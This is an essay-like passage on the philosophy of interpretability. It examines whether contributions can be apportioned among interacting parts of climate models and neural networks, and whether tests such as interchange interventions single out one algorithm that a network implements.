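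Distance irrelevance can be measured from the scores alone, without looking inside the network. But people would have had little reason to sort the scores by the difference between the two numbers until they knew that some networks average points on a circle. The measurement also only separates candidates that people have already thought of, and it classes Sager's networks as clocks even though they have no attention to do the multiplying. For the card shuffles, even perfect knowledge of the scores wouldn't have helped, because multiplying matrices and counting cosets can give exactly the same scores. Researchers had to find out whether the weights contained the matrices.

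## Can the result be divided among the steps?

Creel's structural transparency includes knowing how much each step contributed to the final result, as well as how the steps interact. But when steps interact, there may be no correct way to divide the result among them.

### Climate models

In *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism*, Lenhard and Winsberg (2010) write that scientists have "analytic understanding" of a climate model if they can tell how much each sub-model, such as the one for clouds or sea ice, contributes to the model's successes and failures. They argue that this is extremely difficult or even impossible for global climate models.

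One reason is that the sub-models affect each other throughout the simulation. What the cloud sub-model does at any moment depends on the oceans, the vegetation and the chemistry of the air, so scientists can't run it alone and add its result to the others. Another reason is that programmers build each new sub-model to work with the existing ones, and add kludges that improve the whole model's performance at the time. Later parts then depend on those kludges.

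In a later paper, *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity*, Lenhard adds tuning to the list. Scientists tune a model by adjusting uncertain numbers in it until the output fits observations. Suppose one sub-model makes the simulated planet 2 degrees too warm, and scientists tune another until it makes the planet 2 degrees too cool. The errors cancel, so the model gives the right temperature, but correcting only one of them would make the temperature wrong by 2 degrees.

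Creel accepts that tracing success or failure to a sub-model is a version of structural transparency, but denies that it is enough. Her example is the economist Ray Fair's 1978 model of elections, which implies that a strong economy gets the party in power re-elected regardless of everything else. Later researchers found the correlation fairly robust but still wanted to know what process produced it. We can credit the model's success to its economic component without learning how the economy affects votes.

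That is true, but the missing process is in the electorate, not in the model. Anyone who has Fair's equation knows exactly how it turns economic figures into a prediction. The example therefore shows that identifying which parts of a model make it succeed doesn't explain the thing the model represents. Creel also needs a case, which could have as few as two parts, where people know what each part of a system contributed but still don't know how the parts work together.

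### Two parts, three systems

The three systems below each have parts A and B and a result worth 1. In the first, the result requires both parts. In the second, either part is enough. In the third, each part adds half the result, whatever the other does. The obvious way to measure a part's contribution is to remove it and see how much of the result disappears, as Jonas and Kording did with transistors.

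| | Both required (AND) | Either enough (OR) | Each adds half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Result with A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Result with only A, or only B | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Result with neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss from removing A, or B | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Sum of the two losses | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of A, or B | ½ | ½ | ½ |

The losses add up to the result only in the third system. In the AND system they add up to twice the result, and in the OR system they add up to zero, although the two parts together produce the whole result.

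The Shapley value, in the table's last row, avoids this problem. It comes from game theory, where it divides a coalition's gains or costs among the members. As O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence*, researchers now use it to score how much each input feature contributed to an AI system's prediction. To calculate it for the parts of a system, we start with no parts, add them one at a time, and note how much each addition raises the result. We then average each part's additions over every possible order. For part i in a system of n parts, the formula is:

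φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here S runs through every set of parts that leaves out i, |S| is the number of parts in the set, and v(S) is the result with only those parts present. The fraction is the share of orderings of the parts in which exactly the parts in S come before i. The values always add up to the difference between the result with all the parts and the result with none.

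In the AND system, A adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its value is ½. In the OR system, A adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its value is again ½. Someone who knew only the Shapley values couldn't tell whether the parts depend on each other, replace each other or work separately.

Removing one part at a time distinguishes these three systems, but it is not enough when there are more parts. In a system with three parts, removing one loses nothing whether the system needs any one part or any two. Each part's Shapley value is also ⅓ in both cases. To tell the two systems apart, we have to remove two parts at once, and a large network has too many combinations of parts to test them all.

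Researchers can also start with a run in which they have corrupted the parts and restore one part at a time. Restoring A alone recovers none of the result in the AND system but all of it in the OR system. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) similarly notes that when the parts of an AND-like circuit work in series, corrupting one part at a time finds all of them, but restoring one part at a time finds only the output.

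### Bricks and mortar

The geneticist Richard Lewontin made the general argument against dividing results among interacting causes in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974). If two men lay bricks to build a wall, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. But if one man only makes mortar while the other does all the bricklaying, comparing the volumes of the two materials would be an absurd way to measure what each man contributed. Lewontin thinks it is just as absurd to say how many inches of a man's height are due to his genes and how many to his environment. When causes interact, he concludes, it is "conceptually impossible" to assign each a share of an individual result.

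In *Apportioning causal responsibility* (1988), the philosopher Elliott Sober gives a contrasting case from physics. It makes sense to ask whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity, because one law gives the gravitational force and another the electrical force. We can calculate each force separately and then combine them. The AND system has no such separate laws, since neither part produces anything alone.

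Northcott's *Comparing apples with oranges* suggests that comparisons of this kind may be trivial rather than meaningless. A plant needs both genes and an environment to grow at all. Given either one, adding the other makes the difference between no plant and a full plant, so each gets full credit. These equal credits correspond to the two losses of 1 in the AND column, and they can never show that one cause mattered more.

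Scientists often avoid the difficulty by asking about variation instead, such as how much of the difference in height among plants goes with differences in their genes. Lewontin objects that this is a different question, whose answer depends on the population. Suppose variety X grows to 10 centimetres in cool fields and 20 in warm ones, while variety Y grows to 20 in cool fields and 10 in warm ones. If half the fields are cool, both varieties average 15 centimetres, and so do both kinds of field, so neither variety nor temperature seems to matter. If 90% of the fields are cool, X averages 11 centimetres and Y averages 19, so variety seems to matter a great deal, even though each variety responds to temperature just as before.

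Lewontin recommends studying the full table of what each genotype does in each environment, which geneticists call the norm of reaction. In an experiment on fruit flies, the genetic lines whose larvae survived best at one temperature were often not the best at another. Dividing a result into shares makes sense in general only if each cause has the same effect whatever the other is doing, as in the third system above.

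This is a problem for Creel's requirement that people know "to what extent each individual step contributed". If two steps interact like the parts of the AND system, the result can't be divided between them, and it would be odd to call the program opaque for that reason. The requirement is more reasonable if it means knowing what each step does in every combination with the others, which is like knowing a norm of reaction. But anyone who knows that the AND system needs both parts can work out what each part does in every combination. On this reading, knowing the contributions follows from knowing how the steps interact.

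### Language models that compensate for damage

Researchers who remove parts of language models face the same difficulty. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, which the model uses to score each possible next word. Researchers can therefore calculate a layer's direct effect, the amount its own output adds to a given word's score. Removing the layer should lower that score by at least this much, and usually by more, because later layers may also use its output.

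McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that removing a layer usually lowered the answer's score by less than the layer had contributed. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played (baseball). They removed a layer by replacing its output with the output it gave on other prompts. When they removed attention layer 18 in one example, layer 20 contributed more than before. Some later layers that normally lower the leading answer's score also lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the model, these changes restored about 70% of the lost score.

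McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility for the answer then lies with the layer that produces it in the intact model or with the layers that compensate when that layer is removed. The same question applies to the OR system, and nothing in its table is evidence for either view.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed individual attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer, from several models and tested the models on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right word's score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, they count the other 0.3 as self-repair. They found self-repair in many later layers of models of different sizes and families. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from word to word, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

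Perhaps 30% of the self-repair came from a step that doesn't replace the lost head. Before calculating the final scores, the model divides the running total by a measure of its size. Removing a head often makes the total smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything left in the total counts for more. Suppose the right word's score is 10, of which the head supplies 0.5, and removing the head increases the rest by 2%. The new score is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, so the loss is 0.31 instead of 0.5.

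The result also depends on what researchers substitute for the head's output. When Rushing and Nanda used the head's output from other text in one small model, this rescaling amplified the rest on about 91% of the words they examined. When they used zeros instead, it did so on all of them.

### Backups and counterweights

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that self-repair has a single explanation, which Rushing and Nanda thought unlikely. On this account, later components already counteract an earlier one while it is working, rather than switching on when it fails. When the earlier component is removed, that counteraction stops.

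A single removal can't settle this, as two invented models show. Each has a main part that adds 10 to the right answer's score. In the first model, a counterweight always subtracts 60% of what the main part adds, and the rest of the model adds 6. In the second, a backup adds 6 only when the main part is missing, and the rest of the model adds nothing.

| | Score with a counterweight | Score with a backup |
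| --- | --- | --- |
| Intact model | 10 | 10 |
| Main part removed | 6 | 6 |
| Second part removed | 16 | 10 |
| Both removed | 6 | 0 |
| Main part at half strength | 8 | 5 |

Both models lose 4 points when the main part is removed, and its Shapley value is 7 in both. A researcher could also say that it contributes 10, the amount it adds directly. Each number is the correct answer to a different question, but none distinguishes the two kinds of model. A researcher can tell them apart by removing the second part or by gradually turning down the main part.

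Ahmad and colleagues used the gradual test. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried just over half of the effect on the answer. They then weakened and reversed the signal from these neurons in steps and measured how later components responded.

Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change: 52 acted as counterweights and 16 passed the signal on. Straight lines fitted to the responses at three strengths of change predicted the responses at two intermediate strengths, with a typical error of 9% of a component's range. The response of a backup that activated only after a failure would have stayed flat and then risen. In GPT-2 Small, an older model, seven of the ten attention heads they could test in a well-known circuit also responded roughly in proportion, all as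 counterweights.

This is good evidence that much of the apparent repair in these tasks isn't a reaction to damage. It doesn't show that backups are rare in general. Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 components because their weights promoted or suppressed words for truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere.

Their results also make it harder to give a component a single score. One neuron in Google's Gemma model contributed −2.1 to the right verdict when the model ran normally. When the researchers reversed the main signal strongly enough, the same neuron contributed +3.9. The neuron's contribution varies with the setting of another part of the model, so a single score gives its contribution at only one setting.

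### Do the scores stay the same?

Researchers often use contribution scores to choose a circuit. If different data or different reasonable methods give very different circuits, any one of them is weak evidence of how the network works.

Redundancy alone can cause this. If either of two parts is enough, a search that removes unnecessary parts one at a time will remove whichever it tests first and keep the other. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that the output of Conmy's automated method depends on the order of testing, as well as on the cut-off and the measure of success. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained tiny networks on simple logical tasks and found that several circuits in the same network could each reproduce its behaviour without error.

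Importance scores also depend on the choice of data. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that a connection's importance varies from one input to the next, even when researchers calculate it exactly. Researchers normally average the scores over a limited sample and keep the connections above a cut-off, so a small change in an average can determine whether a connection is kept. This part of the study covered only two tasks in one small model.

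*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a set of about 10,000 and looked for a circuit in each. With a new scoring method, the four circuits were more alike than with a standard method, and they matched the model's behaviour about as well. Some of the instability therefore came from the standard method. But prompts built on different sentence templates activated different circuits. If a sample mixed templates, the scores would depend on how many prompts of each type it contained, as they would if Lewontin's cool and warm fields were mixed.

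*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied many defensible choices at once, including the wording of the prompts, how to remove a component and how to measure the effect. The resulting circuits had an instability of 0.27, compared with 0.42 for random circuits of the same size, so they carried information about the model. But their agreement in function was only 0.015, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This study also covered just one model and one task.

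Other results are much more stable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) ran a method based on 1,000 random deletions forty times for each of 100 image categories. On average, two circuits for the same category shared 97% of the components that appeared in either. The runs differed only in their random choices, so this shows that the method is repeatable, but a different method might repeatedly find a different circuit.

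An engineer who wants to change a model's behaviour may not care exactly which connections a circuit contains, but someone who wants to know the algorithm does. *CircuitSteer* (2026) used circuits to construct steering vectors, patterns that researchers add to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. Circuits found from two samples of examples shared 77% of their connections for toxic language and 58% for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The steering vectors built from them were far more alike, with similarities of 0.90 and 0.97 on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction. Each vector averages over many components, so swapping a few makes little difference.

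Scores for input features can also conflict. O'Loughlin and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which 84% of the practitioners interviewed had seen explanation methods disagree about the same system. In a separate online study, the researchers asked practitioners how they would resolve such conflicts, and 86% of the answers amounted to either an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or not knowing what to do.

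### Locating faults

The best defence of contribution scores is that they help people find faults. O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, points out that climate scientists regularly trace a model's errors to particular parts of it, which Lenhard and Winsberg's argument implies they can't do. When scientists at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in the United States gave their model new data on emissions, its surface temperatures came out too high. They ran the model nearly 300 times with different settings and traced most of the change to the parts that produce clouds, which depend on aerosols (tiny particles in the air).

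Lenhard and Winsberg had relied on large projects that compared models from many institutions and left many errors unexplained. O'Loughlin replies that these projects were difficult for another reason: in one of them, the models came from 31 groups and differed in many ways at once, and nobody knew all of them well. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider had proposed in 1979 that people using models to study cause and effect should make only one change at a time. A team can do this with its own model, but not when comparing 31 existing ones.

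Lenhard and Winsberg could answer that the clouds caused the error only in combination with the rest of the model, so nobody has shown whether they were 100% or 50% responsible. O'Loughlin objects that anyone could use this answer to dismiss every possible diagnosis without looking at the evidence. A repair also doesn't require dividing up responsibility. In the AND system, neither part has a share of the result, yet an engineer who finds A broken knows what to fix. Lenhard and Winsberg may be right that scientists often can't say how far each sub-model is responsible, but that doesn't mean scientists can't find errors.

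A removal test can also mislead someone trying to repair a system. In the OR system, breaking A has no visible effect until B also fails. In the tuned climate model, halving either error would make the overall temperature less accurate, so someone who judged each repair by the final output would leave both errors in place.

Scientists can avoid this trap by checking a part against evidence about the part itself. O'Loughlin describes a 1995 study of 15 climate models, some of which implied that oceans in much of the Southern Hemisphere carry heat north, when they should carry it south. Peter Gleckler and colleagues suspected that the models' clouds were the cause, so they compared the clouds' effect on radiation in each model with satellite-era observations and found important differences. When they redid the heat calculation with corrections based on the observed clouds, the calculated flow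 was southward.

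## What test would show that a system implements an algorithm, and does it single one out?

Removing a part of a system can show that the part matters, but not which step of an algorithm it carries out. Before testing a claim about steps, we have to decide what it takes for a system to implement an algorithm. In early philosophical accounts, the system's states only had to match the states of the computation in order. Many philosophers came to think this condition was too easy to meet, and David Chalmers proposed that the causal relations among the system's parts must match the algorithm as well. Geiger and colleagues make this proposal precise using causal abstraction, a relation in which a simpler model matches a detailed system both when it runs normally and when someone intervenes on it.

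### Translating a network into an algorithm

The account first describes both the algorithm and the system as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that determines its value from the values of other variables. To run the model, we set the inputs and apply the rules in order.

Geiger and colleagues use a task that psychologists have given to children and animals. The participant sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. For example, a pair of squares is like a pair of circles, and a square with a circle is like a star with a triangle.

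An obvious algorithm for this has four inputs, A1 to A4, each 0 or 1. B1 is 1 if A1 = A2, and 0 otherwise. B2 is 1 if A3 = A4, and 0 otherwise. The answer C is 1 ("alike") if B1 = B2, and 0 otherwise.

Geiger and colleagues also wrote out a small neural network for the task by hand. Its activation function, ReLU, changes negative numbers to 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged.

- First hidden layer: h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4), h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3)
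- Second hidden layer: g1 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4), g2 = ReLU(h3 + h4 − h1 − h2), g3 = h1 + h2, g4 = h3 + h4
- Output: y = ReLU(g1 + g2 − 0.99g3 − 0.99g4)

The network outputs 1 if y is 0, and 0 if y is above 0. The sum h1 + h2 is the size of the difference within the first pair, and h3 + h4 is the size of the difference within the second.

The last two output weights have to be negative. If they were +0.99, the input (1, 0, 1, 0) would give y = 1.98, and the network would answer 0 even though both pairs are different. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) gives a longer version of the example and subtracts the two differences in the same way. The subtraction also lets the network handle other numbers. In (5, 4, 3, 0), the pairs differ by 1 and by 3. Without the last two weights, y would be 2 and the network would answer 0. With them, the total is 2 − 3.96, which ReLU changes to 0, so the network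 correctly answers 1.

The network has many more variables than the algorithm, so we need to translate one into the other. *Causal Abstraction* shows that any such translation combines three operations: ignoring some variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values into one. In this example, we ignore the second hidden layer. We then merge h1 and h2 into a single variable that corresponds to B1 and equals 1 if h1 = h2 and 0 otherwise. We do the same with h3 and h4 for B2.

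Under this translation, the network implements the algorithm if two procedures always give the same result. In one, we intervene on the network, run it, and translate the outcome into the algorithm's variables. In the other, we translate the intervention first, make it on the algorithm, and run that. As a formula:

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, i is an intervention on the network, ω(i) is the matching intervention on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's.

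### A swap that both should survive

Interchange interventions are a convenient way to check this requirement. We run the system on one input, called the base, but swap in values from its run on another input, called the source. In the table, the base is (1, 1, 0, 1), the source is (1, 0, 1, 1), and the swap affects h1 and h2.

| | Base | Source | Base with h1 and h2 from the source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
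| h1, h2, h3, h4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| g1, g2, g3, g4 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| y | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Network's answer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B1, B2 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Algorithm's answer | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both the network and the algorithm change their answer from 0 to 1. After the swap, the rest of the network computes as if the first pair were different, although its inputs are still the same.

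Swaps like this can rule out algorithms that behaviour alone can't. A rival algorithm could compare A1 with A3 and A2 with A4, then check whether the two results agree. For inputs of 0s and 1s, its output always matches the first algorithm's, because both amount to checking whether the number of 1s is even. If the network ran the rival, with h1 and h2 holding the comparison of A1 with A3, then swapping their values from the source (1, 1, 1, 0) into the same base should change the output from 0 to 1, because A1 and A3 match in the source but not in the base. But h1 and h2 are 0 in both runs, so the output stays at 0.

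Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches that of the hypothesised algorithm. The 16 possible inputs here give 256 ways to choose a base and a source. When we swap h1 and h2, the first algorithm matches the network in all 256 cases, an IIA of 1. The rival matches in 128, an IIA of 0.5, which is no better than guessing. If the base and source are always the same input, the swap does nothing and IIA is ordinary accuracy.

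*Causal Abstraction* describes a check of the longer version, whose inputs are shapes of three kinds. There are 81 possible inputs, so there are 6,561 swaps for each of the two intermediate variables and 531,441 ways to swap both using two sources. The network passed every test. For larger networks, researchers have to test a sample of the swaps.

Using values from other inputs also avoids a mistake that setting neurons to zero can cause, which is concluding that neurons hold information about the input just because the model needs them. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), Yavuz gave a small language model questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. Setting 12 chosen neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while setting random neurons to zero made almost no difference. But the lead hardly changed when Yavuz gave the 12 neurons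 their values from questions about other capitals. Their activations were almost the same for every question, so they contributed something the model needed but apparently nothing about a particular city.

### Why trained networks need a rotation

In the hand-built network, each variable of the algorithm has its own pair of neurons. Trained networks rarely separate variables this clearly. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the difficulty using a network that computes "and" from two inputs, p and q. Its two hidden neurons are h1 = 0.94p − 0.34q and h2 = 0.34p + 0.94q, and it answers "true" if h1 + h2 is more than 1.8. It gives the right answer for all four combinations of inputs.

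Suppose we guess that h1 stands for p and h2 for q. Take the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 1). In the algorithm, replacing the base's p with the source's gives "true and true", which is true. In the network, h1 is 0.60 in the source and h2 is 0.94 in the base. Their sum is 1.54, so the network outputs "false". The other 15 combinations of base and source match, which gives an IIA of 94%. But the single failure shows that the network doesn't implement the algorithm under this translation.

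The translation is at fault, because the network stores p and q as coordinates on axes tilted by 20° from those of the neurons. We can undo the tilt by calculating 0.94h1 + 0.34h2, which always equals p, and −0.34h1 + 0.94h2, which always equals q. If we swap the first of these quantities and then restore the tilt, the hidden neurons become 0.60 and 1.28. They now add up to 1.88, and the answer is "true". With this translation, all 16 combinations match.

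This rotation is an example of an alignment map, an invertible function that re-describes a network's internal state so that parts of it can be matched to an algorithm's variables. The new description has a block of coordinates for each variable, plus a block for activity irrelevant to the algorithm (*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, 2025).

In a layer with hundreds of neurons, nobody could guess the right rotation. Distributed alignment search finds it by gradient descent:

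1. The researchers choose an algorithm, a layer of the network, and the number of coordinates for each variable. They start with some initial rotation.
2. They run the network on a base and a source, rotate both internal states, and copy the coordinates for one variable from the source to the base. They then undo the rotation and let the network finish.
3. They compare the network's answer with the answer the algorithm gives after the same swap.
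4. They adjust the rotation slightly to make the answers agree more often, and repeat the process with other inputs. The network's weights never change.

*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version that also learns how many coordinates each variable needs. Restricting the search to rotations matters because if researchers allow any invertible map, almost every network that does a task can be matched to every algorithm for it.

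In their 2023 experiments, Geiger and colleagues trained a network on the task with two pairs, using random lists of numbers as the objects. When they searched for groups of neurons matching the two comparisons, the best IIA in the first layer was 0.60. With a learned rotation, it reached 1.00. An alternative algorithm that stored the first object's identity and left all the comparing to the last step scored no more than 0.55. They also looked for the first object's identity within the coordinates for the first comparison, and scored only about 0.5. The layer seems to hold the result of the comparison and not just the objects.

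In another experiment, the researchers took a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "a man is talking to someone in a car" follows from "a man is talking to someone in a taxi". Their algorithm checks whether the changed word follows from the original one, as "car" follows from "taxi", and reverses the result if the sentences contain "not". They found a rotation that also gave a perfect score, an IIA of 1.00. But a second rotation could split the coordinates for "the word follows" into two parts, one for each word, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The model could therefore have been storing the two words and comparing them later. Replacing both words with another pair also replaces the relation between them, so the perfect score couldn't show that the model had already worked out the relation.

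Geiger and colleagues also ran the search on networks with random weights, which performed at chance. No rotation raised the IIA in small networks, but it did rise when the hidden layer was far larger than the 16 input numbers. They take the experiment as evidence that the search can't create new behaviour out of random structure. However, the rise means that a search through enough neurons can improve the score of an algorithm the network never learned.

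### Counting the explanations of tiny networks

An IIA of 1 shows that an algorithm passes the test, but other algorithms may pass it too. An explanation is non-identifiable when two or more incompatible explanations pass the accepted tests. To find out how often this happens, Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough that they could try a very large number of explanations on each. Many of these networks learned "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A typical network had two hidden layers of three neurons each.

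The researchers first looked for circuits by running parts of a network by themselves and keeping those that always gave the right answer. They then tried to read every neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or". One XOR network had 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 readings each, or 45,543 in all. The researchers then worked in the opposite direction, starting with just two algorithms for XOR and trying to match their intermediate values to groups of neurons. They found 159 placements with an IIA of 1, including some for each algorithm.

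A circuit in another of their XOR networks, with 24 readings, shows how a handful of neurons can have hundreds. One neuron's activation is highest when neither input is 1, lower when one of them is, and lowest when both are. To read the neuron as a logic gate, we must choose a cut-off between "on" and "off". With a cut-off of 0.321, the neuron is on only when neither input is 1, so it means "neither". With a cut-off of −0.003, it is off only when both are 1, so it means "not both". A second neuron allows the same two readings. XOR is true when "not both" is true and "neither" is false, so the circuit can be read as computing XOR with either neuron in either role. In half of the 24 readings, the first neuron means "not both" and the second means "neither", and in the other half their meanings are swapped.

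Méloux and colleagues count these readings as incompatible, and the readings do assign different gates to the same neurons. But they conflict partly because the researchers allowed only yes-or-no variables. If each neuron can stand for the number of inputs that are 1, one description covers both readings.

The test with interchange interventions was much more selective. In the same network, the researchers tried all 56 XOR formulas up to a certain length, and only four passed, in 12 placements. Two of the four formulas were "A or B, and not both" and "not (both or neither)". They fit the same neurons with the meanings of "on" and "off" reversed, and few people would call them different algorithms. The other two are related in the same way, but they work out XOR and then needlessly check "A or B" again. If each pair counts as one algorithm, the test reduced 56 candidates to about two. It left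 more doubt about where the algorithm's steps were located, because two neurons were equally good candidates for "A or B".

The large totals are therefore poor estimates of how many different procedures a network might be running. But even the selective test seldom left a single answer. In networks trained on one logic gate, an average of 2.7 algorithms passed, with nearly ten placements in total.

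The number of explanations also grew quickly with the size of the network:

| Neurons in each hidden layer | Median number of circuit readings | Median number of perfect placements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement, and none had exactly one circuit reading. These medians exclude networks for which the researchers found no explanation. The circuit counts are too low, because the researchers only had the resources to examine circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

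Training a network on several tasks instead reduced the number of explanations. When networks with three neurons in each hidden layer learned up to six gates at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose to four, then levelled off. Méloux and colleagues had expected a fall because a network that learns more tasks has fewer neurons to spare for each. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which learn a huge number of tasks, but they are also far larger than these networks.

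Changing the training didn't solve the problem. Adding noise to the training inputs reduced the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, but raised the average number of readings from 107,000 to 285,000. The noise had no clear effect on the number of algorithms that passed the interchange test. Several explanations also fitted untrained networks that happened to compute a gate. This is less worrying than it sounds, because those networks did compute the gate.

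The researchers also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s. It had 784 inputs and two layers of 128 neurons, followed by a narrow section with three neurons per layer. They couldn't list all the circuits in the whole network, but they found 3,209 in the narrow section. Any of these can be attached to the rest of the network, so the whole network has at least 3,209 circuits. This shows that the problem persists with realistic images. It is weaker evidence that the problem persists in larger networks, because the section they searched was as small as the XOR networks.

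### Is one useful explanation enough?

Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation need not be unique if it helps people predict and control the system. They mention a dispute about distributed alignment search, in which critics argued that its interventions can activate pathways the network doesn't normally use. The method's defenders answered, among other things, that the resulting explanations still let people predict and manipulate the network.

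This is a good reply for an engineer whose needs match the tests. But explanations that match on the tested inputs may differ on new ones. The hand-built network passes every swap when its inputs are 0s and 1s. For the input (200, 0, 1, 0), the numbers within each pair differ, so the answer should be 1, but y is 199 − 198.99 = 0.01, so the network's answer is 0. The algorithm correctly describes the network over the range we tested, but fails when one difference is about 200 times the other.

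For this reason, Geiger and colleagues set a higher standard for a good explanation than for a true claim about implementation. An algorithm is a better explanation if it predicts the system's successes and failures on inputs that nobody used to find the algorithm. Suppose a child solves the task with shapes and faces by comparing each pair and then comparing the results. If the child can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we would expect the child to solve the task with arrows too.

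*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) also takes a practical view of explanations but doesn't treat usefulness as a solution to the problem. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. According to the paper, anyone who believes a network runs one particular algorithm needs evidence that singles out that algorithm. It recommends that researchers state in advance which questions an explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure error. If several explanations then do equally well, it recommends reporting all of them rather than one. It also recommends running the same method on a randomised copy of the network to see what score it gives when there is nothing to find.

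### Would stricter tests help?

Preferring the simplest explanation rules out some alternatives but doesn't always leave only one. Sun and Toneva note that without some such requirement a circuit is never unique, because we can always add a variable that does nothing. But simplicity didn't single out one explanation in the experiments of Méloux and colleagues, who also doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* observes that two minimal explanations can be mirror images of each other. If either A or B is enough to produce a result, "A does it" and "B does it" are equally simple.

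Another option, suggested by Méloux and colleagues, is to require an explanation to account for every part of the network or justify leaving a part out. They attribute this requirement to the theory of causal abstraction. Geiger and colleagues use a more lenient definition, which let us ignore the whole second hidden layer of their example. The stricter rule would help in the case of A and B, because a full account would mention both parts, so we wouldn't have to choose between them.

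Researchers can also make more kinds of intervention, which can rule out explanations but never add new ones. It is hard to know which tests to add. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that in a large network, nobody knows in advance which combinations of parts will be informative.

### Does the problem disappear in real language models?

Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks are very different from language models, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at larger scales should show why. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for the problem in GPT-2, an early language model. They used a popular test in which the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to". The model succeeds if it rates "Mary" as more likely than "John".

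The researchers searched for a small set of connections that could do this with all the others set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each about 4% of the model's total, and both got every sentence right. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the distinct connections in the two circuits combined. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. When the researchers looked for 20 circuits, the set of connections common to all of them kept shrinking.

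This is strong evidence that a circuit can do the task without being the only one that can, but weaker evidence that GPT-2 normally uses all these circuits. When the researchers deleted the first circuit and kept everything else, the model got only 46% of the sentences right, even though 93% of the second circuit was still in place. So the second circuit works when everything else is off, but what remains of it after the first is deleted isn't enough when the rest of the model is running. The 96 shared connections may be essential to both circuits, or the other connections may interfere. With more than 32,000 connections to switch on or off, the search might also find combinations that do the task in a way the intact model doesn't. Chen and colleagues even found a circuit with only three connections.

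Yavuz tested small groups of neurons in newer models. The models answered two-step questions, such as who the villain is in the story whose hero is the main character of *The Lion King*. The right answer is Scar, and the intermediate answer is Simba. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and set them to the values they had when the model was asked only for the intermediate answer. This usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer, while doing the same to 12 random neurons never did.

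Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. Changing the answer rarely required the whole group, and a single neuron was sometimes enough. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model only slightly preferred the right answer, and in 4 of the 13 where its preference was stronger. Yavuz calls this comparison exploratory, partly because the cutoff between slight and stronger preferences was chosen by looking at one model's results.

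These subsets don't necessarily correspond to different algorithms. The neurons' effects roughly added up, so each neuron seems to have pushed the answer partway towards Simba. Any subset with a large enough combined effect would then change the answer, and a smaller lead would take a smaller effect to overcome. A group of neurons that changes an answer isn't necessarily the mechanism behind it, but one procedure spread over many neurons would produce the same results.

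The evidence on whether different circuits carry out different computations is mixed. *Explanation Multiplicity* cites a study that varied the inputs for a single task and found structurally different circuits that performed the same computation, which is called "phantom specialisation". In the paper's own experiments, however, the circuits were not interchangeable.

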